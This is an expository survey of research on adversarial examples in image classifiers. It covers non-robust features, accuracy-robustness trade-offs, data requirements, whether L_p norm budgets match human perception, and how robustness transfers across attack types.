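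Even if such limits apply to photographs, they may not explain why today's networks are fragile. Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarial training already produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, so an ordinary network must be far less robust than any such limit allows.

### Non-robust features

Many accounts treat adversarial examples as faults in a network. Tanay and Griffin, for instance, argued in 2016 that overfitting can tilt a decision boundary so that it passes close to real images. Suppose every real image has x₁ = 1 or x₁ = −1, depending on its class, and x₂ = 0. The boundaries x₁ = 0 and x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 both classify every real image correctly. An attacker who can change both coordinates must move an image by 1 to cross the first boundary but only about 0.1 to cross the second. If adversarial examples are faults of this kind, better training might remove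 them.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the perturbations alter patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

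average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but not after a small adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor "has ears" over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Two networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same faint patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

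To test this, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 in four steps.

1. Train a network adversarially, and let g(x) be the list of values in its last layer before the class scores.
2. For each training image x, start from another training image chosen at random.
3. Use gradient descent to alter the pixels of that starting image until its list of values is close to g(x).
4. Give the result the label of x, and train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

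The random starting image's features are unrelated to the new label, so only the features the robust network used should remain predictive. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They tested every new network on the original test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L_2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L_2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
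| ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on "robust" images was not attacked during training, yet it classified nearly half of the test images correctly when they were attacked at the smaller budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered its accuracy by no more than two points. Changing only the training data can therefore give a network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does.

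### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, used PGD on an ordinary network to perturb the image towards that class, and labelled the result as that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had an L_2 norm of at most 0.5. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a cat labelled "deer", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

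| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Scores on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because it groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones of very unequal size (118 of the 203 original classes are dogs).

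The bottom row is stronger evidence because every cat in that training set is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". A network that learned what a cat looks like from this set would misclassify real cats as deer. The new network could classify real images correctly only by learning from the perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the label in unperturbed photographs.

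The researchers trained five network designs on images of this kind. The designs that learned most from another network's perturbations were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples, which supports the researchers' explanation of transfer.

### Replies and counterexamples

When the target class is random, slight changes to robust features explain some of the learning more simply. An attack can shift these features towards the new label, giving the network a weak but consistent cue to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such cues could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Fixed targets avoid this problem because the visible features always point to the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them.

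Nakkiran then constructed adversarial examples that carry no such features. He trained ten extra networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same task, and for a target class t he minimised

J(f, x′, t) + average over i of J(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term makes the attacked network f output t, and the second keeps the other networks' predictions correct. On CIFAR-10 with an L_infinity budget of 8/255, both this method and PGD fooled the attacked network almost every time.

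| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | New network trained on the examples, scored on true labels | The same network, scored on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network that had learned from what the pictures visibly show would give the shifted labels. A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned only this visible content. Even with the PGD examples, the network in this test learned visible content better than hidden patterns, whereas with L_2 attacks the order was reversed (33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones). How strongly a network favors hidden patterns over visible content therefore depends on the attack.

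He also showed how such faults can arise. He gave 10% of the black and white images the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image, although a classifier robust to changes of up to 0.9 exists. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

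Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing a network's faults would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that generalise. Nakkiran's result does not contradict that claim, and the fact that his examples fail to transfer further supports the link between transfer and shared features.

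The formal definition of a non-robust feature is weaker than the experiments. Nakkiran objected that every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. One can take a robust feature, such as overall brightness, and add a useless term that an attacker can change at will, and the sum counts as useful but non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their framework allows this, but replied that an attack on such a feature would alter only the useless term, so a network trained on the perturbed images could not have learned to classify real ones.

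### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments and tried to measure the mixture. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting parameters and compared the copies' average output before and after an attack. To get a score, they divided the change by the typical difference between two real images of the classes involved. A score near 1 means the attack shifts the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means the attack exploits a fault in one particular network.

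For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an L_infinity budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget. Faults specific to one network thus matter mainly for very small perturbations, and at the standard budget PGD almost always makes changes that other copies also respond to. Ordinary PGD examples are also more stable than those made by Nakkiran's method. After random flipping, cropping, rotation or recolouring, the network still gave the wrong target answer 95% of the time for PGD examples, but returned to the correct answer 86% of the time for examples made by Nakkiran's method.

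The score counts transfer between copies as a sign of real features in the data. But copies of one design might also share a weakness unrelated to the data, which the score would mistakenly count as a feature.

Crawford and colleagues also examined why "robust" training images give only partial robustness. At 8/255, their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained normally on robust images kept 2.0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) interpreted a similar gap as evidence that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the network trained on robust images had reverted to using non-robust features. When they built another set of images from that network's features, the images resembled those built from an ordinary network. If so, the procedure never fully removed non-robust features from the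 data, and we can learn little from the gap about what robust features could achieve on their own.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

If networks rely on non-robust features because those features are useful, giving them up should cost accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues described a simple task of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones:

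x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, x₃, …, xₙ₊₁ = ηy + noise, with independent standard normal noise

With p = 0.95, n = 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature barely predicts y on its own, but the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 (an L_infinity bound) can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attack is too small to flip the sign of x₁, so the classifier that uses only x₁ remains 95% accurate.

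Every classifier in this setting faces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input have the same distribution as those of a clean −1 input, and only x₁ still distinguishes the two. A very accurate classifier must follow the weak features in the rare clean cases where x₁ is wrong, so it will also follow them when an attacker has altered them. A classifier with clean error rate e has a robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p), which here is 19e. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

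This proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't show that they do for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar task in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. A real conflict in the data could explain the lower clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models, but so could a shortage of data or flaws in the training methods.

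### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust classification can need far more training examples than ordinary classification. In their model, the images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution in n dimensions, with one class centred on θ and the other on −θ. The entries of θ have size about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about n^(1/4), up to a constant factor.

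Multiplying a single labelled example by its label gives a list of weights equal to θ plus noise. On a new image, the contributions of θ add up over all n values while the noise largely cancels, so ordinary accuracy is high. But an attacker can exploit every weight, including the part that is only noise, and shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is roughly nσ, which is larger than the useful score of about n. Averaging m examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√m, so reducing it to the size of θ's entries takes about σ² examples, which is of order √n. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388.

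The gains from millions of synthetic training images on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this account. So is the performance of a network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15, which correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The Gaussian model's exact numbers do not apply to photographs, which do not form Gaussian clouds.

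A shortage of data cannot fully explain adversarial examples. If a network's weights reflected only sampling noise, a new network trained on its adversarial examples would not learn to recognise real cats. Ilyas and colleagues regard the data-shortage and non-robust-feature explanations as compatible. Robust training discards non-robust features, so it has less information to use in each image and should need more images.

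### The images a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation in March 2026. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. If each class's manifold spreads through nearly all of image space, every image must be close to all of them, so a small perturbation can move it into any class.

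To sample the set, they started from an image of pure random noise and followed the gradient of the class's probability until it passed the threshold. They measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of n perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k.

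For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, or about 20 by another estimation method. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, it fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust.

To show why the dimension should matter, they calculated the expected squared distance from a random point to a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in n-dimensional space. One term, (n − d)/6, comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For CIFAR-10, this term falls from about 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060.

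The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility, because the sampling method may have produced it. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. With a robust network, the search must change the image much more, which replaces much of the noise with patterns typical of the class. The measured dimension would then fall simply because the network is harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the search travelled farther where the dimension was lower, and that distances from real photographs were similar, but both results would be expected whether or not high dimension causes fragility.

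Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image scores above 0.9, all sufficiently close images do too. The participation ratio therefore measures how widely the samples spread rather than the set's dimension. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it includes every image a network would accept but only the photographs someone happened to take. People would also recognise a cat in slightly noisy photographs, and including those would add many dimensions to their set.

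Testing whether the dimension affects robustness would require changing it directly. Salvatore and colleagues suggest reducing it as a route to robustness, which none of the 18 networks' developers had tried. If a training method reduced the dimension without using attacks and robust accuracy rose, that would be good evidence for their explanation. Sampling from starting points other than noise would show how much the measured dimension depends on where the search begins.

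### Superposition

Research from 2025 links adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer can represent each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. If there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a change in one feature slightly alters the values the network computes for others.

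An attacker could exploit these overlaps by changing many features a little. Suppose a layer has 400 neurons and its feature directions are random. Two directions then overlap by about 0.04 on average, ignoring the sign. Changing 1,000 other features by 0.025 each, with the right signs, shifts the reading of a target feature by 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.025 = 1, which could be enough to make an absent feature seem fully present. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up, but here they add up across features inside the network instead of across pixels.

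The clearest tests use toy networks, in which researchers choose the features and know where each one is represented. When a network represents more features, an attacker also has more features to change, so a link between the number of features and fragility does not by itself show that overlap between features causes the fragility. Superposition is also not necessary for fragility, because an attacker could still alter useful, non-robust features directly if every feature had its own neuron.

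### What would separate the explanations?

Most of these accounts can be true together. Non-robust features may explain what PGD changes in an image, while overfitting explains the additional examples that only one network gets wrong. Random noise probably disrupts non-robust features more than robust ones, which would connect non-robust features to the findings of Ford and colleagues. Superposition could be one way a network comes to rely on fragile patterns. But the evidence contradicts both the claim that all adversarial examples are accidents of training and the claim that all of them are useful features.

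To tell how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed.

| Proposed cause | Change to make | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | make the network less linear without hiding its gradients | no clear gain in robustness |
| Non-robust features | train only on images that keep robust features | partial robustness, but the removal is incomplete |
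| Overfitting | use more data with ordinary training | mixed results on ImageNet |
| Too little data | use more data with adversarial training | clear gains on CIFAR-10 |
| High-dimensional class regions | reduce the dimension without training on attacks | untested in the 18-network comparison |
| Superposition | give the same features more neurons | hard to do when the features are unknown |

Crawford and colleagues came close to such an experiment with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters change slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 3/255, it cut the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. It left the average L_2 change needed to alter features shared with other copies of the network at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. With sharpness-aware minimisation, robust accuracy at 3/255 rose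 only from 3.7% to 7.5%, so removing many of the network-specific faults left the network almost as easy to fool.

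## Does a small norm match what people see?

Robustness tests use the norm as a stand-in for human judgement. Researchers assume that no change within the budget alters the correct label, and they hope that the budget covers the changes a person would ignore. Neither is true in general. A harmless shift can have a large norm, and a small change in the right place can turn one object into another. The clearest examples, though, need larger budgets than the one researchers normally use on ImageNet.

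### A shifted 8 and an 8 turned into a 0

Suppose someone draws an 8 in white (1) on black (0) on a five-by-five pixel grid. Moving it one pixel to the right leaves it an 8, but erasing its centre pixel turns it into a 0.

```
original     shifted      centre erased
###..        .###.        ###..
#.#..        .#.#.        #.#..
###..        .###.        #.#..
#.#..        .#.#.        #.#..
###..        .###.        ###..
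```

The shift changes two values in each of the three solid rows and four in each of the two rows with a gap, for a total of 14.

| Change | L_0 | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift by one pixel (still an 8) | 14 | 14 | 3.7 | 1 |
| erase the centre pixel (now a 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small rotations have a similar effect. Suppose a vertical line is 28 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Rotating it 4 degrees about its middle and rounding to whole pixels moves the seven pixels at each end sideways by one, which darkens 14 pixels and lights up 14 others. Erasing the line darkens 28 pixels. Either way, 28 values change by 1, so the slight tilt and the deletion have the same size in every L_p norm.

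Rotating and shifting a photograph slightly can leave it looking almost the same but far from the original in L_p distance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports figures for two CIFAR-10 photographs changed this way. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L_2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change (the L_infinity distance) was at least 0.87. These distances are roughly 30 times the usual budgets of 0.5 for L_2 and 8/255 for L_infinity. Such changes can also fool networks trained on norm-bounded attacks.

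Changes to colour and texture can also be large but hard to notice. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that alter either one without a norm bound. When people saw an altered picture beside the original for three seconds and had to choose the realistic one, they chose the recoloured version 47.6% of the time and the retextured version 43.3%. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

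Real images of different classes can also be close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) leaves out the 1s in MNIST, many of which look like 7s, and finds a 7 and a 9 with an L_2 distance of only 3.21, closer than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. L_infinity separates these two digits better, because at least one pixel differs by 0.996, so a ball of radius 0.3 around one does not contain the other. But this comparison covers only digits already in the dataset, and an attacker can make new ones.

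### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two errors by comparing a classifier f with a human reference labeller O. Both errors involve an image x that f classifies correctly and a changed image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x). The model changes its answer and the person does not.
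- Excessive invariance: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x). The person changes their answer and the model does not. The person must still recognise some class in x′, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity. Images that exploit excessive invariance are called invariance-based adversarial examples.

If the ball around x contains an x′ that people assign to another class, a classifier that gives one answer throughout the ball must be wrong about x or x′. If that answer is the label of x, a standard robustness test counts it as correct on x′ too, because the test applies the label of x to the whole ball. In the extreme case, no perturbation can change the answer of a classifier that gives the same answer for every image, but that classifier is right about only one class.

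A smaller budget avoids this problem but leaves out harmless changes. In the tiny example, an L_2 budget below 1 excludes the 0, but it also excludes the shifted 8, so the classifier may get the shifted 8 wrong. Any budget large enough to include the shifted 8 also includes the 0.

A search for changed answers cannot find excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the concentric-spheres task, using radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Its classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten coordinates, which hardly affects its accuracy on random points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer stays the same. For a typical point, the change has an L_2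 norm of about 0.7. But no attack that keeps the point on the inner sphere can change the answer, so an ordinary robustness test there would find no fault.

### New digits inside the norm ball

Jacobsen and colleagues, and then Tramèr and colleagues in a larger version of the study, made invariance-based adversarial examples from MNIST digits. To alter an 8, for example, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits and picked the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. For the L_0 attack, it grouped the pixels that differed between the two images and copied over the fewest groups needed to turn the 8 into a 3. The typical successful change affected 25 of the 784 pixels. For the L_infinity attack, the program moved the 8 as far towards the 3 as the budget allowed.

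Tramèr and colleagues also edited 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. With a budget of 0.4, they could dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, leaving the two close in shade. Forty people then labelled the edited images, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new label.

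| Images | Attacks that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| L_0, automated | 55% |
| L_infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L_infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L_infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L_infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the automatically generated images that people had given a new label. The table shows how often each network agreed with that label.

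| Network | L_0 images | L_infinity 0.3 | L_infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| adversarially trained, L_infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| adversarially trained, L_2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network did best in all three columns, though the middle one is based on only about 21 images.

Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5, and its developers had reported 60% robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that the threshold protects against most small changes because they don't push a pixel past 0.5. But it also erases any stroke fainter than 0.5, so if faint strokes are added to a 1 and a person now reads it as a 4, the classifier still labels it a 1.

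A certificate does not prevent this error. One network from 2019 came with a proof of at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any L_infinity change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated images at that budget, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. The 63% and 12% figures equal the shares of images to which people still gave the original label, as expected for a network that almost never changes its answer. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which may no longer be correct.

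In the experiments, networks trained at budgets below 0.1 already agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, and agreement fell further as the training budget rose. Balls that contain two classes can't explain the drop at small budgets, because they should cause errors only at large ones. Training at 0.2 also made networks worse on images changed by 0.3 or more, so the excessive invariance extended beyond the training ball.

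Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can learn features that work on such digits but do not define them. One example is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but they still did worse than an undefended network.

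### A human study of three norms

Sharif and colleagues tested 399 people on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dividing them among three studies, one per norm. They showed each person unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images altered to mislead both people and a network. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes.

For the L_0 study, a team member made the misleading digits in a photo editor. For the other two norms, the team used gradient attacks guided by SSIM, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. They kept SSIM high for the ordinary examples and low for the misleading ones.

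| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Human accuracy, unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two changes of the same size can therefore affect people very differently. The L_0 result is the strongest, because participants were nearly as confident about the misleading digits as about the unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, their confidence fell from over 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, so many of them may have seen a degraded image rather than a different object.

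The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. An L_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget, and an L_∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at smaller budgets.

### Does the problem reach ImageNet at 4/255?

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For ImageNet, they gave illustrations, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. These replacements had L_2 lengths of 19 and 22, and random noise of the same length was imperceptible. But both exceed the usual budget of 4/255, which limits the L_2 length of a change to a 224 by 224 image to about 6.1. The replacements also change many individual values by far more than four levels. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a perturbation of 16/255,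 four times the usual budget, that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) shows that a perturbation's effect on people depends heavily on its direction. With an L_2 budget of 30, perturbations made with adversarially trained networks changed about 90% of people's answers, while those made with ordinary networks had little effect. This budget is about five times the largest L_2 change possible when each pixel value can change by at most 4/255.

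At 4/255, an attacker can shift an object and its background by up to four brightness levels each, so the object can vanish only if the two differ by at most eight levels. Few labelled photographs depend on an object that faint. Classes that differ in fine texture, such as similar dog breeds, may be at more risk, but none of these studies measured how often people change their label for an image altered within 4/255. The studies give little reason to think that the labels in the usual ImageNet test are often wrong.

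An L_2 budget is riskier because the attacker can concentrate the change in one place. A budget of 3 could change a patch of about 9 by 9 pixels by a fifth of the brightness range, enough to disguise a very small object. On CIFAR-10, labels may be unreliable even at an L_inf budget of 8/255, since Bartoldson and colleagues attribute their predicted plateau in robust accuracy near 90% to attacked images that people also misclassify.

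An ImageNet network trained at 4/255 might be insensitive to larger changes that people notice, as the MNIST networks were beyond their training budgets. To test this, researchers would need altered photographs with new human labels.

### Can small perturbations sway people?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks on networks transfer to people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to blur images as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then perturbed ImageNet pictures to fool all ten networks at once. The changes were 32 brightness levels, large enough to see. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

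Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but made it almost harmless to networks. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data, since the numbers of participants match, and puts the average increase in errors relative to this control at 4 to 9 percentage points.

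To test whether the perturbation had merely hidden important details, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. People chose the attacker's class more often than chance, which a loss of detail would not explain. With no time limit, people generally still saw the original object. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects that the effects were small, the changes were visible, and the study needed more controls for other distortions.

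Veerabadran and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by using changes of only 2 to 16 levels and setting no time limit. They showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, they perturbed one version of a picture (of an omelette, say) towards "cat" and the other towards another class. They asked about each class in turn, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the answers. In three such experiments, each with about 390 participants, people's choices matched the networks' outputs an average of 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

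At a budget of two levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were guesses, it would have determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

These results contradict the claim that people are completely immune to small adversarial perturbations, but they do not show that such perturbations change what people think a picture contains. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, the participants made relatively few mistakes, even at a perturbation size of 16 levels. An image attacked within 4/255 can therefore usually keep its original label, even if the perturbation slightly influences people's choices in a forced comparison.

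Studies of more conspicuous adversarial images disagree about how closely people's judgments match networks' labels. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could anticipate how networks would label images ranging from television static to photographs. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers.

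### Distances based on perception

Several measures could replace the L_p norms, but they have similar flaws. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM gave a similarity score of only 0.36 to a horse and a slightly rotated copy. It gave 0.95 to two portraits with different people's faces, but 0.87 to a portrait and a noisy copy. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the smallest changes people could notice. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances based on a network's internal values all failed to match human judgement. The L_3 norm, which researchers rarely use, came closest.

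LPIPS, a learned distance, compares the internal values that a trained network computes for two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a scaled list of values from several layers of the network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed letting an attacker make any change that keeps d below a limit. These changes can include slight shifts and changes of colour that a norm ball leaves out. In a study of five other kinds of attack, including recolouring and small distortions of shape, LPIPS correlated well with how easily people noticed the change.

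However, φ is a neural network, so an attacker can target the distance by looking for an image that a person sees as different but that has almost the same φ, or for an invisible change that moves φ a long way. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, so a distance based only on those activations would be zero. LPIPS uses several layers, which should make such collisions harder to find but does not rule them out. The study of LPIPS included attacks limited by the distance itself, but they were designed to fool a classifier, not to find the most visible change within the limit.

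Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, so anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. This standard is stricter than a robustness test needs, because it applies to every pair of images, however far apart. A test needs only a region around each image in which people keep the same label, and a region that included small shifts and rotations would already cover harmless changes that a norm ball misses. Sharif and colleagues recommend checking any similarity measure with human participants.

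## Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

A network trained against one attack usually becomes somewhat more robust to others, an effect researchers call robustness transfer. The gain is largest when the new attack resembles the training attack, and it can be close to zero when the new attack changes colours or covers parts of the picture.

### A larger budget in the same norm

Adversarial training rewards correct answers only inside the norm ball, so a decision boundary may lie just outside it. To find out how quickly the protection runs out, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and attacked each one at six budgets. The attacks were targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class, so untargeted ones would have given lower accuracies. For each type of attack, they calculated

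score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies at those budgets)

The best accuracy is the highest reached by any network trained against that same attack. The L_infinity budgets are in brightness levels, and the L_2 budgets use brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks was trained against: L_1 changes, warping, fog, snow, striped noise and changes to JPEG-compressed data.

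| Training | Clean accuracy | L_infinity score | L_2 score | Score on six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L_infinity, 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L_infinity, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L_infinity, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L_infinity, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L_2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
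| L_2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L_2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training a network at one level gave it some protection against larger perturbations. It averaged 28% accuracy over six L_infinity budgets from 1 to 32 levels. Even if it matched the best network at one level, it must have averaged at least 17% over the other five budgets, where the ordinary network averaged at most 5%. But accuracy should not rise as the budget grows, so this network can have reached at most 42% at 8 levels, compared with 66.9% for the best network.

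Raising the L_infinity training budget from 4 to 32 levels improved the L_infinity score but lowered the scores for L_2 and the withheld attacks. Testing with only L_infinity attacks would have missed these declines. Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain them, because the network trained at an L_2 budget of 18.8 had even lower clean accuracy and still scored 50.5 on the withheld attacks.

### Why another norm covers different directions

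For an image with two values, the L_infinity ball is a square, the L_2 ball is a circle and the L_1 ball is a diamond. The square extends farthest from its center at the corners, where both values change, while the diamond extends farthest at its points, where only one value changes. The shapes differ far more when the image has more values.

An L_infinity limit and an L_1 limit can each allow changes that the other forbids. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L_infinity attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change all 150,528 values by that amount, for a total L_1 change of about 2,360. An L_1 attacker with a budget of 20 cannot make a change that large, but can turn 20 values from fully dark to fully bright, which the L_infinity limit forbids.

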